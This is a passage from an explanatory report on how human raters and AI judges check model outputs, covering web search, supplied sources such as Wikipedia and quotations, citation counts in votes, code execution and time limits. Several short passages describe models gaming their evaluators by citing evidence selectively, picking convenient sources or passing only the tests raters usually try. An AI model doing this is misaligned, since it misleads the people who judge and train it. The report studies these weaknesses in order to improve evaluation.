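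This explanation is incomplete, because searching narrowed the gap by 1.9 to 5.0 points in studies 2, 3 and 4. People in those studies gave a verdict before they searched, whereas a rater normally judges an output only once. Studies 1 and 5 are closer to ordinary labelling, and there the gap widened, though by amounts small enough to be due to chance.

Averaging can also hide individual mistakes. If search misleads liberals about some articles and conservatives about others, averaging the ratings of a politically balanced panel will cancel many of the errors. People may also have searched better in some experiments than in others. Experienced crowd workers, for example, may write better queries than ordinary survey respondents. But study 5 also used crowd workers, and it found the largest increase in belief in false articles.

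Other experiments have not settled the question. *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* also reports that encouraging people to search increased belief in both false and true news. But showing people the full article instead of just the headline and opening helped them tell true from false, as did giving them information about the source.

In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, by contrast, searching made misinformation seem less credible to participants. The 104 participants rated the content of misleading videos at 2.2 on a five-point credibility scale before searching and 1.9 afterwards. They already doubted the videos before searching, which may have shaped what they looked for. The topic alone can't explain the result, because study 4 of Aslett and colleagues was also about COVID-19 and found the opposite.

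### How crowds of searchers compare with experts

The study by Roitero and colleagues shows how much the method of combining labels matters when raters can search. Ten workers judged each of 180 statements on each of three rating scales. The gold labels came from two fact-checking organisations, PolitiFact in the United States and RMIT ABC Fact Check in Australia. The researchers removed both organisations' pages from the search results so that workers couldn't copy the experts' verdicts. If workers had copied them, high agreement with the gold labels would have shown only that they could find the verdicts.

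Individual workers barely agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.07 and 0.13). But when the researchers averaged ten ratings per statement and merged PolitiFact's six levels into a true half and a false half, the averages clearly separated the two halves. *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) describes a similar pattern for statements about COVID-19, where workers' combined judgments agreed well with the experts'.

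Majority voting worked less well than averaging, and left many statements with a higher truth rating than the experts had given them. Voting discards the doubts of workers who disagree with the majority, some of which an average would keep. Developers lose the same information when they reduce several searchers' verdicts to a single "correct" or "incorrect".

Roitero and colleagues had no group without search, so their results don't show how much search contributed. The workers probably didn't search for long. They earned $1.50 for judging eleven statements and answering a short survey, which the researchers had calculated would come to at least $7.25 an hour. That implies about 12 minutes for the whole task, or little more than a minute per statement.

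### Questions that need an expert

More time and better searching may not help a rater who doesn't understand the subject. Evidence for this comes from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be "Google-proof". Rein and colleagues, who created it in 2023, tested the questions on skilled people from outside each field, who had unrestricted access to the web and spent more than 30 minutes on average. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), they got 34% right, while guessing among the four options would give 25%. People who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after a correction for flaws they later identified.

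Suppose such a non-expert becomes a rater, works out their own answer to each question and accepts a model's answer only if it matches. They would accept 34% of the model's correct answers and, if their own mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, 22% of its wrong ones, so their labels would contain only a little information about which answers are correct. An expert using the same method would accept 65% of the correct answers and 12% of the wrong ones.

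The false positive rate could be higher than 22% in practice, because models may choose the same wrong options that raters find convincing. A model's written explanation, which the GPQA test did not include, might help a rater see why an answer is right, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could mislead the rater.

The specialists designed these questions to be hard to answer by searching, so the non-experts' 34% accuracy is weak evidence of how well people check ordinary facts. It also does not show what current models can answer. GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset often used to test models, is a poor basis for estimating non-experts' general ability because it includes only questions that both expert validators got right and most non-experts got wrong.

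The full set does show that web search and half an hour do not make a layperson's label equivalent to an expert's. A search engine can return a page on the right reaction or theorem, but the rater still has to know which terms to search for and whether the page applies. The lawsuit task in Wineburg and McGrew was easier in this respect, because everyone could recognise the answer once they found it.

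### When the search page begins with an answer

Since most of these experiments were run, many search pages have begun to open with an AI-written summary, such as Google's AI Overviews. A rater who reads only the summary still chooses the query, but doesn't choose a page, judge its source or compare it with another. The label may then depend more on the model that wrote the summary than on the pages listed below it.

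*AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) tested a summary of the top five results in a social science search engine. People who saw the summary clicked on slightly fewer results, rewrote their queries slightly less often, and may have found the work less demanding. The researchers had no expert judgments of which documents were relevant, so they could not tell whether people found better material. They also checked the summaries for only ten queries, but found errors serious enough that they recommended checking summaries for omissions and invalid document identifiers.

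AI search summaries save raters time when they are right, but when one is wrong, many raters may read the same mistake and check no further. Developers may not know this has happened. In *Althea* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted fact-checking, one group did its own searching, and the researchers had to rely on participants' reports of how they searched. Someone who reports having searched may have compared three sources or read one AI summary.

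### What a search-assisted label measures

When a rater can search the web, the label measures how well the sources the rater found support the claim. If the claim is about the year the Forth Bridge opened, this is almost the same as measuring whether it is true. If it is a day-old rumour, the label may reflect which outlets have covered the story so far. For a graduate chemistry question, the label also depends on whether the rater can recognise the relevant page.

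Adding raters helps most when they search differently. Suppose 30% of searches on a false claim lead to misleading pages, and raters believe whatever they find. If five raters search independently, a majority will be wrong about 16% of the time. If all five paste in the same headline and see the same results, they will all be wrong 30% of the time. Their labels will also be unanimous, which will make them look more trustworthy than the divided labels from independent searches.

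## When raters judge against supplied sources

A developer can remove the differences between raters' searches by giving every rater the same source, such as a web page, a quotation or an encyclopedia. The label then records whether the source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. These can differ when the source is wrong, incomplete or not meant literally.

| Claim | Source | True? | Supported? | Rater who searches | Rater who has only the source |
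|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People use all of their brain | An article debunking the "10 percent" myth | Yes | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| Hibo Wardere published a memoir about female genital mutilation | Wikipedia, which did not mention the book | Yes | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| Drinking Red Bull gives you wings | A page quoting the company's slogan | No | Yes | Rejects | Accepts |
| Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023 | Wikipedia, which gives November 2020 | No | No | Rejects | Rejects |

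The brain and Red Bull claims come from *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), and the other two come from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). Raters marked the Red Bull answer as supported.

### Evidence that the model selects

Developers began showing raters the evidence a model had gathered because checking facts from scratch was slow and unreliable. In 2021 OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web, copied passages from the pages it opened and cited them in its answer. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (*WebGPT*, 2021) asked raters to compare two such answers. In the full procedure, they judged how trustworthy the references were, marked how well each claim was supported, and then decided which answer was more useful overall. A comparison took about ten minutes.

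Raters counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. They did not have to do their own research, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective. Training used only the final choice between the answers, so the reward model learned a mixture of support, usefulness and coherence.

The team used nearly the opposite protocol to compare WebGPT with popular answers from Reddit. It removed the references, hired new raters and told them to check doubtful claims with a search engine. WebGPT won 69% of these comparisons. It won 56% when raters judged from references, but those comparisons were against answers written by people using the same browser, so the two figures don't show how much the protocol mattered.

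Raters for GopherCite, the DeepMind system in Menick and colleagues' paper, saw one word-for-word quotation with each answer. They decided whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. The quotation counted as support only if it convinced them, without further information, that the whole answer was true. Under the instructions, an answer was also unsupported if the rater happened to know it was false. The label therefore depended partly on the rater's own knowledge, so a historian and a layperson could both follow the instructions correctly and still disagree about a false answer that its quotation seemed to support.

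DeepMind then built Sparrow, which held conversations and showed raters a short extract from a web page. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), raters judged 78% of the answers Sparrow gave with evidence to be both plausible and supported by that evidence. Glaese and colleagues warn that such answers are not necessarily correct, and they did not investigate whether the sources were trustworthy. Some of the researchers also checked a separate set of conversations against outside sources, first rating each answer without considering its evidence, then rating the evidence. They judged around 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. Because the two figures come from different conversations, they don't show how often supported answers were also true.

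Menick and colleagues had raters judge the same GopherCite answers with and without its quotations, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters who saw the quotations found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. Raters who instead saw lists of correct and incorrect answers found only 22.2% truthful and informative. At least 37% of the answers must therefore have passed the first test and failed the second. Nearly all the answers were informative, so those that failed the second test were mostly judged untruthful.

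Ordinary questions would probably produce a smaller gap, but part of the problem comes from requiring a quotation. Few pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model can find a quotation for the slogan more easily than for the true answer. The raters' comments suggest that they knew such claims were untrue but accepted them as supported.

A model can also learn to cite evidence selectively. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure rewards references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Menick and colleagues give the example of citing one study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it. A rater who has only the quotation cannot detect the omission. Both teams suggest debate as a remedy, in which a rival model would quote evidence against the claim.

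### A definition that leaves truth out

Researchers at Google proposed a stricter definition of support in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement is "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary listener would agree with "According to this source, [statement]". Raters first decide whether they can understand the statement in its context. If a chatbot has been discussing George Harrison's first solo album and adds "he was 25 years old", they judge whether the source supports the claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. A page that gives his birth date and the release date supports this claim, even if it never states his age.

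Rashkin and colleagues' definition of attribution deliberately excludes whether the statement is true. They leave source quality to separate measures, so a rater who knows the source is wrong should still mark a statement it supports as attributable. GopherCite's instructions would have led the same rater to mark that statement as unsupported.

The "according to" test might also have caught the Red Bull answer. The page attributes the claim to a slogan, so "According to this page, Red Bull gives you wings" misreports the page. More careful wording can therefore keep some false claims from passing, but not those that a source presents as fact.

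Raters still need some knowledge and reasoning to apply the test. In one of the paper's examples, a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. To see that this supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, a rater has to add the numbers correctly and know that these three films make up the trilogy.

### When the source is silent

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, so one label for the whole answer hides a lot. FActScore divides an answer into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. For a single answer, the score is

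f = (number of facts the source supports) / (number of facts in the answer)

A model's FActScore is the share of facts in each answer that a given source supports, averaged over the questions the model answers. Min and colleagues hired freelance fact-checkers to mark each fact in biographies written by three AI systems as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58.3%.

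The label "Not supported" covers both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims that it doesn't mention. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims with this label from Perplexity AI, a system that searches the web. For 13 of them, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. For another 7, raters had to read a whole page, and often rejected the claim because the page didn't mention it. One of these was the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities.

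Wikipedia would probably list a famous actor's major film role, so its absence there is reasonable evidence that the claim is false. Absence is much weaker evidence against a claim about a charitable donation, or almost any claim about an obscure person. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported facts about people who are rarely written about. They found support for 3, including the one about Wardere's memoir. A model that states true facts missing from Wikipedia will therefore score lower than its actual accuracy.

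FActScore assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, states the same assumptions. These assumptions don't always hold, even for biographies. Wikipedia gave two starting years for Tim Fischer's term as Australian ambassador to the Holy See. It also had a page titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)" about a man who patented a metal detector decades after Alexander Graham Bell invented one, and raters disagreed about whether this made him an inventor. Such cases were uncommon, and two raters gave the same label about 91% of the time.

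### Were the human labels wrong?

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) compared these human labels with those of SAFE, an AI judge that checks each fact with Google Search. SAFE agreed with the human label on 72% of facts. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements themselves, with full internet access, and judged SAFE right in 76.

The human raters answered a question about Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers answered one about the web, so some of the 76 human "errors" may be correct answers to the question the raters were asked. This makes the result weaker evidence that an AI judge is more accurate than people.

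Min and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how many of the human raters' apparent errors were correct judgments about Wikipedia. Out of 1,000 facts, SAFE and the raters would disagree on 280, and the researchers would side with SAFE on about 213. The raters would label roughly 270 of the 1,000 facts "not supported". If a tenth of those facts have support elsewhere on the web, as in the check on obscure people, 27 labels would be correct about Wikipedia but wrong about whether the fact is true. That is about one in eight of the apparent errors. However, the tenth comes from a tiny sample, 3 out of 30, which is compatible with anything from about 3% of the errors to a third of them.

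Different rules about relevance could increase this number. Min and colleagues' raters marked a fact as irrelevant if it depended on an unsupported one. For example, after rejecting the claim that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, they marked "*Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show" as irrelevant, although it is true. About 14% of all labels were "irrelevant", some for this reason.

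Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the rest. If raters chose between only two labels and made mistakes independently, 91% agreement would imply that each was wrong about 5% of the time, or on roughly 50 facts in 1,000, far fewer than 213. This suggests that raters tended to share most of the apparent errors, because they all missed the same evidence or all followed the same instructions.

Some shared errors were mistakes even by the Wikipedia standard. Of the 30 Perplexity AI facts, 3 were mislabeled by that standard, usually because the evidence was on a page other than the person's own. Rechecking the 76 facts against Wikipedia alone would separate such mistakes from labels that were correct by the Wikipedia standard. Without that check, the 76% shows that SAFE was the better guide to what the web supports, but not that it would be better at the task the raters were given.

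### Citations that attract votes

People who vote on a public website may notice that an answer cites evidence without reading it, whereas paid raters can be told to read it. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing answers from two AI systems that search the web. Voters tended to prefer the answer with more citations. In a Bradley–Terry model, the coefficient for citation count was 0.209, so one extra unit on the study's normalised scale raises an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even comparison from 50% to about 55%.

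For around 800 conversations, an AI pipeline checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large an increase in preference (coefficient 0.27) as supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

These are correlations, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways. The "irrelevant" category also included claims that went only slightly beyond what the page supported, which a voter might reasonably forgive. Even so, training a model on these votes would do little to make it cite pages that support its claims rather than pages merely on the same topic. Min and colleagues had found a similar lack of connection between citation and support in Perplexity AI's answers, where 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones had citations.

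Votes also varied with the type of source cited. Responses that cited Wikipedia got slightly fewer votes, and those that cited social media or community blogs got slightly more. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia pages are often too broad for the question or too old for recent news. If so, voters were judging how well the source suited the question, and checking only whether the source supports the claim would not measure this. A developer who trained a model on these votes would reward a different kind of citation than a developer who used Wikipedia as the standard.

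### Who chooses the source

A "supported" label is weaker evidence of truth when the model chooses the source, because the model can search until it finds a page that supports its claim. Suppose half of a model's claims are true, and it can find a supporting quotation for 95% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. A claim with a supporting quotation is only 61% likely to be true. Suppose instead that the developer fixes one reference work in advance, which supports 70% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. A supported claim is now 93% likely to be true, but raters will reject 30% of the true claims.

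When raters search for evidence themselves, the model can no longer select it, but the quality of the label depends on how well they search. A developer who chooses the source for them avoids both problems but takes responsibility for the source's gaps and errors. Wikipedia, for example, is better for checking biographies of well-known people than of obscure ones, and no single reference work covers everything people ask a chatbot.

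The developer can also choose a source that contains the answer. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checker PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale. They measured accuracy with macro F1, which gives each of the six ratings equal weight and has a maximum of 1. Standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 from memory. With summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best result was 0.90, up from 0.27 without them, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*.

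But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, which was also the gold label. When models received six summaries, the one for the claim in question was among them 98% of the time. The high scores therefore mainly show that models can find and repeat a relevant verdict, not that they can weigh good evidence. Removing the verdicts from the summaries would have tested whether they can.

The web-search results had a milder form of the same problem. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, more than half as much as the summaries did, and 46% of its answers linked to the PolitiFact article on the claim it was checking. Roitero and colleagues had prevented this in their study of crowd workers by removing fact-checkers' pages from the search results. Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a page. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence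 of how current models would do.

Even a model that cites only reputable sources can favour some over others. DeVerna and colleagues found that almost all the news sites the GPT models cited had good reliability ratings, but that these sites leaned left overall, even with PolitiFact excluded. This could reflect a bias in the models, in their search tools or in the supply of reliable reporting. A rater who sees only the quotations the model selected cannot tell which of these is the cause.

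## When raters can run code and calculate

Raters who can run a program don't have to predict what it will do from reading it, because they can see what it does on the inputs they try. Their labels then reflect whether the program worked when they tried it, rather than whether it looked right. This is better evidence of correctness, but the program could still fail on other inputs.

Suppose someone asks a model for a Python function that returns the average of a list of numbers, or 0 if the list is empty. The model writes:

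```
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The function adds up the numbers and divides by how many there are. On an empty list it divides by zero and stops with an error.

| How the rater judges the function | What the rater finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Reads it | The formula for an average is right | Correct |
| Runs two tests | [2, 4] gives 3, and [5] gives 5 | Correct |
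| Runs a full test suite | The same results, plus an error on the empty list | Incorrect |

The two tests add little because they check the part of the function that was already easy to verify by reading. An experienced programmer who checks every division might spot the bug without running anything. The tests could even make the label worse if such a programmer sees them pass and stops reading.

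If a bug affects a share p of inputs, n randomly chosen tests will reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a bug that affects 5% of inputs, two tests find it 10% of the time, 20 tests find it 64% of the time, and 59 tests find it 95% of the time. But raters don't choose inputs at random. If the bug appears only on empty lists, whether a rater finds it depends on whether they usually try one. A model trained on their labels may therefore learn to pass only the tests people usually try.

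Whoever writes a full test suite decides which inputs matter and what the right outputs are. If the request had not mentioned empty lists, an error might have been acceptable for them, since Python's own function for the mean raises one. Two suites could therefore lead to different labels for the function being tested, even if neither contained a mistake.

### What a calculator checks

Suppose a hall has 37 rows of 48 seats, and a model answers that the hall has 1,756 seats. A rater without a calculator may estimate 40 × 50 = 2,000, see that the answer is about the right size and ends in the right digit, and accept it. A rater with a calculator gets 1,776 and rejects it.

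Now suppose the question adds that two rows are closed, and the model answers "37 × 48 = 1,776 seats". The multiplication is correct, but only 35 rows are open, so the right answer is 1,680. A rater who only repeats the model's multiplication on a calculator will accept the wrong answer, and the label will reflect only that the arithmetic was correct. A rater who sets up the problem before looking at the model's working is more likely to notice the closed rows.

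### How well programmers judge code

Programmers often miss errors in short pieces of code. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, surveyed 86 Python programmers. Each saw ten functions with AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that check whether a program's output meets some condition, and decided whether each assertion described the function correctly. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If half of all assertions are correct, an assertion that a participant accepts has only about a 59% chance of being correct.

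Some of the errors appear only on particular inputs. For example, one function returns the numbers that two lists have in common, without repeats. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returns [1], but a wrong assertion expects [1, 1]. Running the assertion on these lists would expose the error, but running it on lists without repeats would not. Explanations in plain English didn't help participants overall, and poor explanations made them more confident than no explanation did. Kaufman and Murali did not compare reading code with running it, so their results show how much room there is for improvement but not how much running the code would help.

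In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared an easy way of running code with a harder one. They gave 17 programmers, mostly students, two tasks with five AI-written suggestions each. For eight participants, the editor automatically displayed the program's values at each line. The other nine had to press a "Run" button and add print statements to see intermediate values.

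The eight people with the automatic display had no validation failures. The other nine had six in 18 attempts. In three of these they accepted wrong code, and in the other three they ran out of time before they finished checking. Within each task, however, the difference was three failures among nine people versus none among eight, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.206).

All three wrong acceptances came in a task to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair in a tie. None of the suggestions was correct. One participant never ran the code. The other two ran a single suggestion on the supplied example and did not notice that two pairs were tied. One of them also trusted a code comment that said ties were resolved alphabetically, which was false. The example did trigger the bug, but participants needed to know the correct output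 to recognize it.

The automatic display also reduced the time participants spent reading. In the other task, which involved analysing a table of data, participants with the display spent a median of 14% of their time in the panel that listed the suggestions, compared with 30% for the other group. Earlier research that Ferdowsi and colleagues cite found that programmers run AI-written code less often than they skim it, because running it takes longer. As with web search, raters who are given a way to check may not use it.

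Raters who see a program's output can still misjudge the code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that some earlier studies found looking over a program's results to be a successful check, while others found that it made people overconfident in wrong results. To measure how running code affects judgment, an experiment would have to stop some participants from running it. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) tested two kinds of help with judging AI-written code, but even its control group could copy the code into a programming environment.

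### Votes on programs that people have run

BigCodeArena is a public site where people compare programs after seeing them run. A visitor asks for a program, two anonymous models write one each, and the site can display the resulting web page, game, diagram or text. The visitor can try out both programs, edit the code, and vote for one, for a tie or for "both bad". Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *BIGCODEARENA* that they collected 14,123 conversations over five months and kept 4,731 votes, all from conversations that had at least two requests and in which the code was run.

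Visitors could vote without running the code, but the researchers left any such votes out of their rankings. They did not measure how running the code affected human labels, because they had no record of how the same people would have voted after only reading it. A comparison with the discarded votes would be hard to interpret, because people who chose to run the code may have been more careful, or may have asked for programs with more to look at.

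Zhuo and colleagues did measure the effect on AI judges. They had 15 models predict the human vote, first from the code alone and then with execution results such as error logs and screenshots. Thirteen models improved. The table gives four examples.

| AI judge | Agreement with human votes, code only | With execution results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
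| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

For the seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the average gain was about 15 percentage points on diagrams, 9 on problem solving, 5 on web pages and 3 on creative coding. Diagrams may have benefited most because it is hard to tell from their code whether boxes overlap or labels are readable.

The people whose votes served as gold labels had seen the programs run, and screenshots gave the AI judges a view closer to what those voters saw. This would raise agreement even if the voters cared only about appearance, so higher agreement does not prove that the judges became better at recognising correct programs.

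### What visible output adds besides correctness

Running a program can reveal how it looks and how pleasant it is to use. In one of Zhuo and colleagues' examples, two models write code for a photo gallery. Both versions seem reasonable when read, but only one produces a working and attractive grid when run. Voters could also judge aspects such as correctness, efficiency and interface design separately, but this was optional, and they could combine these aspects in any way in their overall vote.

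Raters who run code can learn more about its appearance than its correctness. Suppose two models each build an online shop. One shop is attractive but charges for delivery twice, and the other is plain but correct. A programmer who reads the code may find the double charge but will have only a rough idea of the design. Someone who opens both shops sees the design immediately but may never reach the checkout, and so may choose the broken shop. That choice is a reasonable record of which page they liked, but a developer who treats it as a label for working code will train the model on appearance instead of correctness.

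Instructions affect how raters judge a working page. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had two experts judge 100 pairs of working web pages from a public voting site. The experts agreed with the original votes only 53% of the time (77% excluding ties) and with each other 65% of the time (91% excluding ties). They then judged 50 pairs using a checklist of yes-or-no questions about what each page should contain and do, and their agreement with each other rose to 92%. They had working pages both times, so the checklist probably explains most of the increase. It may have reduced mistakes or given the experts a shared definition of "better".

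Li and colleagues used checklists to label 654 pairs, then tested AI judges on them. The best judge, GPT-4.1, matched the labels 70.3% of the time, compared with 84.6% for humans. Adding a screenshot to the code helped much less than execution results had on BigCodeArena, raising GPT-4.1 from 69.6% to 70.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 67.6% to 70.2%. One possible reason is that the researchers had already removed pages that were blank or failed to load, which are the easiest cases to judge from a screenshot.

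A screenshot also doesn't show whether a button works. In a separate test with 502 cases, AI judges decided whether a web page could perform a particular task. GPT-4.1 read the code, while UI-TARS-1.5, an AI agent that operates a computer through its screen, tried to use the page. Both were right 75.1% of the time, but their published precision and recall imply that they made very different errors.

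| AI judge | Working features accepted | Non-working features accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 90% | About 44% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, using the page | 70% | About 19% |

GPT-4.1 often accepted code that looked relevant but did not work. Letting an agent try the page more than halved the false positive rate, but the agent also rejected working features when it used them incorrectly. A human rater could similarly mark a program as broken after failing to install a package it needs.

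### AI judges with and without tools

AI judges that only read code can miss basic failures. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), judges scored answers to 421 Python questions without running the code. Their scores hardly changed when syntax errors prevented the code from running. Running the code showed clear differences between the models that had written it.

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave AI judges three tools: web search for checking facts, code execution, and a maths checker that runs code to do calculations. The system selects the tools that suit the two answers, then runs them and uses the results to choose the better answer. If no tool seems useful, it uses an ordinary AI judge instead.

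Tools helped with judging long factual answers, but how much depended on the judge's prompt. The researchers had planted errors in one answer of each pair. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o chose the other answer 63% of the time without tools and 81% with them. With a more detailed prompt, which also asked it to write its own answer first, it did so 78% of the time without tools and 80% with them. Better instructions alone therefore produced much of the gain that search did. Non-expert human raters chose the right answer 77% of the time when they did not declare a tie.

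The largest gains were on hard programming problems, where, with the detailed prompt, accuracy rose from 38% to 72%. The starting accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, possibly because GPT-4 had written the incorrect programs and the judges, also GPT models, preferred its style. If so, running the code helped by overriding a bias that human raters may not share. On simple programming problems, where GPT-4-type judges were already right more than 97% of the time, the tools lowered accuracy by up to 9%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that running the code introduced new errors.

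The maths checker is the closest of these tools to a calculator, and its results were mixed. On 116 hard word problems, judges with tools reached only about 56%, and the detailed prompt without tools did better. GPT-4o had got all of these problems wrong, so a judge built on it might misunderstand them too, and correct arithmetic would not fix that. On a different set of maths problems, the tools beat the detailed prompt. Of the 30 mistakes the researchers inspected, the system had chosen the wrong tool in 9, and the judge was wrong both with and without tools in 18.

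AI judges can also learn when to use a tool. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge called TIR-Judge to write and run Python code while judging answers. To earn full reward, the judge had to reach a correct verdict with no more than three code runs, all free of errors. On questions about safety or general helpfulness, it earned full reward only if it used no tools. TIR-Judge beat other judges that reason in text by up to 6.4% when scoring single answers and 7.7% when comparing pairs. These gains reflect its training as well as its access to code, so they don't show how much running code contributed.

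*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it tested the same models as judges with and without tools. Each judge saw a record of what an AI agent had done, such as editing a spreadsheet, and decided whether the agent had succeeded. With tools, the judge could also open the finished file, query the database or search the web. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 records. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.

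Tools raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. For GPT-5 mini, the gain ranged from less than 2 points on one type of database task to 31 points on PowerPoint slides. Tools did not always make up for a weaker model, since GPT-5 mini with tools still scored below Gemini 3 Pro without them (75.1). GPT-5 mini with tools rose to 76.0 at medium reasoning effort but fell to 73.8 at high effort, so more reasoning did not reliably help.

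### From AI judges to human raters

These experiments show that running a program or inspecting a finished file can give an AI judge information it misses when it only reads. An AI judge can also assess the same program twice, once with the execution results and once without, with no memory of the other attempt. This comparison is harder with people, because someone who has seen a program crash can't then judge it as if they hadn't, so an experiment with people needs separate groups or different programs.

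The gain for AI judges is a poor guide to how much people would gain. BigCodeArena gave its AI judges the execution results, but a human rater has to decide whether running the code is worth the effort and which inputs to try. People also start with different abilities. Someone who can't read code might go from guessing to a fairly good judgment by opening a web page, while an expert judging a three-line function might gain almost nothing.

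A direct test would randomly assign programmers to either read or run the same programs, with the same question and pay, and score their labels against a full test suite hidden from them. It should also record every input they try, so that researchers can tell whether a rater who accepted the averaging function saw the error on an empty list and dismissed it, or never tried an empty list.

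## How time limits change a judgment

Searching the web, reading a source and running a program all take time, so a limit on raters' time also limits how much they can use their other tools. "A minute per item" can refer to a time limit, a time allowance or time spent. A time limit is enforced by removing the output from the screen or closing the task. A time allowance is how long the developer expects or permits raters to take, often without enforcing it. Time spent is the recorded time, including any breaks. Pay per item can also act as a limit, even if the instructions mention none. A rater who earns 30 cents per item and wants to make $15 an hour can spend an average of only 72 seconds on each one, even if the allowance is longer.

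Developers often set a flat payment by estimating how long a task will take, and the estimate can be far off. Lim and Huang (2024), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, cite earlier work in which variation in workers' actual times led to overpayment of 168% in one case and underpayment of 16% in another. They propose a time limit to keep hourly pay near its target. An underpaid rater has a reason to hurry, as in the earlier example of a check that took more time than its possible earnings justified.

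A project deadline can change the task raters do. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments that leave something unstated, the researchers planned for five people to label every item. When time ran short, they had the two fastest labellers check other people's labels on part of the data instead of labelling it from scratch. The checkers agreed with the original labels more often than the original labellers agreed with one another, because they were choosing among existing interpretations.

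### What extra time buys

People who decide faster tend to make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. The drift-diffusion model explains it by treating a choice as a build-up of noisy evidence. The evidence drifts toward the option the person prefers, with random wobbles on the way, and the person chooses when it reaches a threshold. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the formulas for a simple version:

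P(A over B) = σ(2a × r)

average decision time = a × tanh(a × r) / r

Here r is how much more the rater values A than B, and a is the threshold, or how much evidence the rater waits for. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. In the standard choice model, β sets how closely choices follow values. The first formula is that model with β = 2a, so β depends partly on how patient the rater is. The table shows the effect of doubling the threshold, with time in arbitrary units.

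| Pair of outputs | Threshold a | Rater picks the preferred output | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close (r = 0.5) | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Close (r = 0.5) | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |
| Clear (r = 2) | 1 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| Clear (r = 2) | 2 | 99.97% | 1.00 |

On the close pair, a patient rater makes less than half as many errors but takes more than three times as long. On the clear pair, the extra time barely improves accuracy.

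In the model, the rater has the relevant evidence from the start and only needs time to weigh it. But a rater who has not reached the paragraph that settles a question does not yet have the evidence to weigh. A time limit can therefore cause random errors, or it can stop every rater from reaching the evidence, which creates a bias that averaging their labels will not remove.

### Judgments that take a fraction of a second

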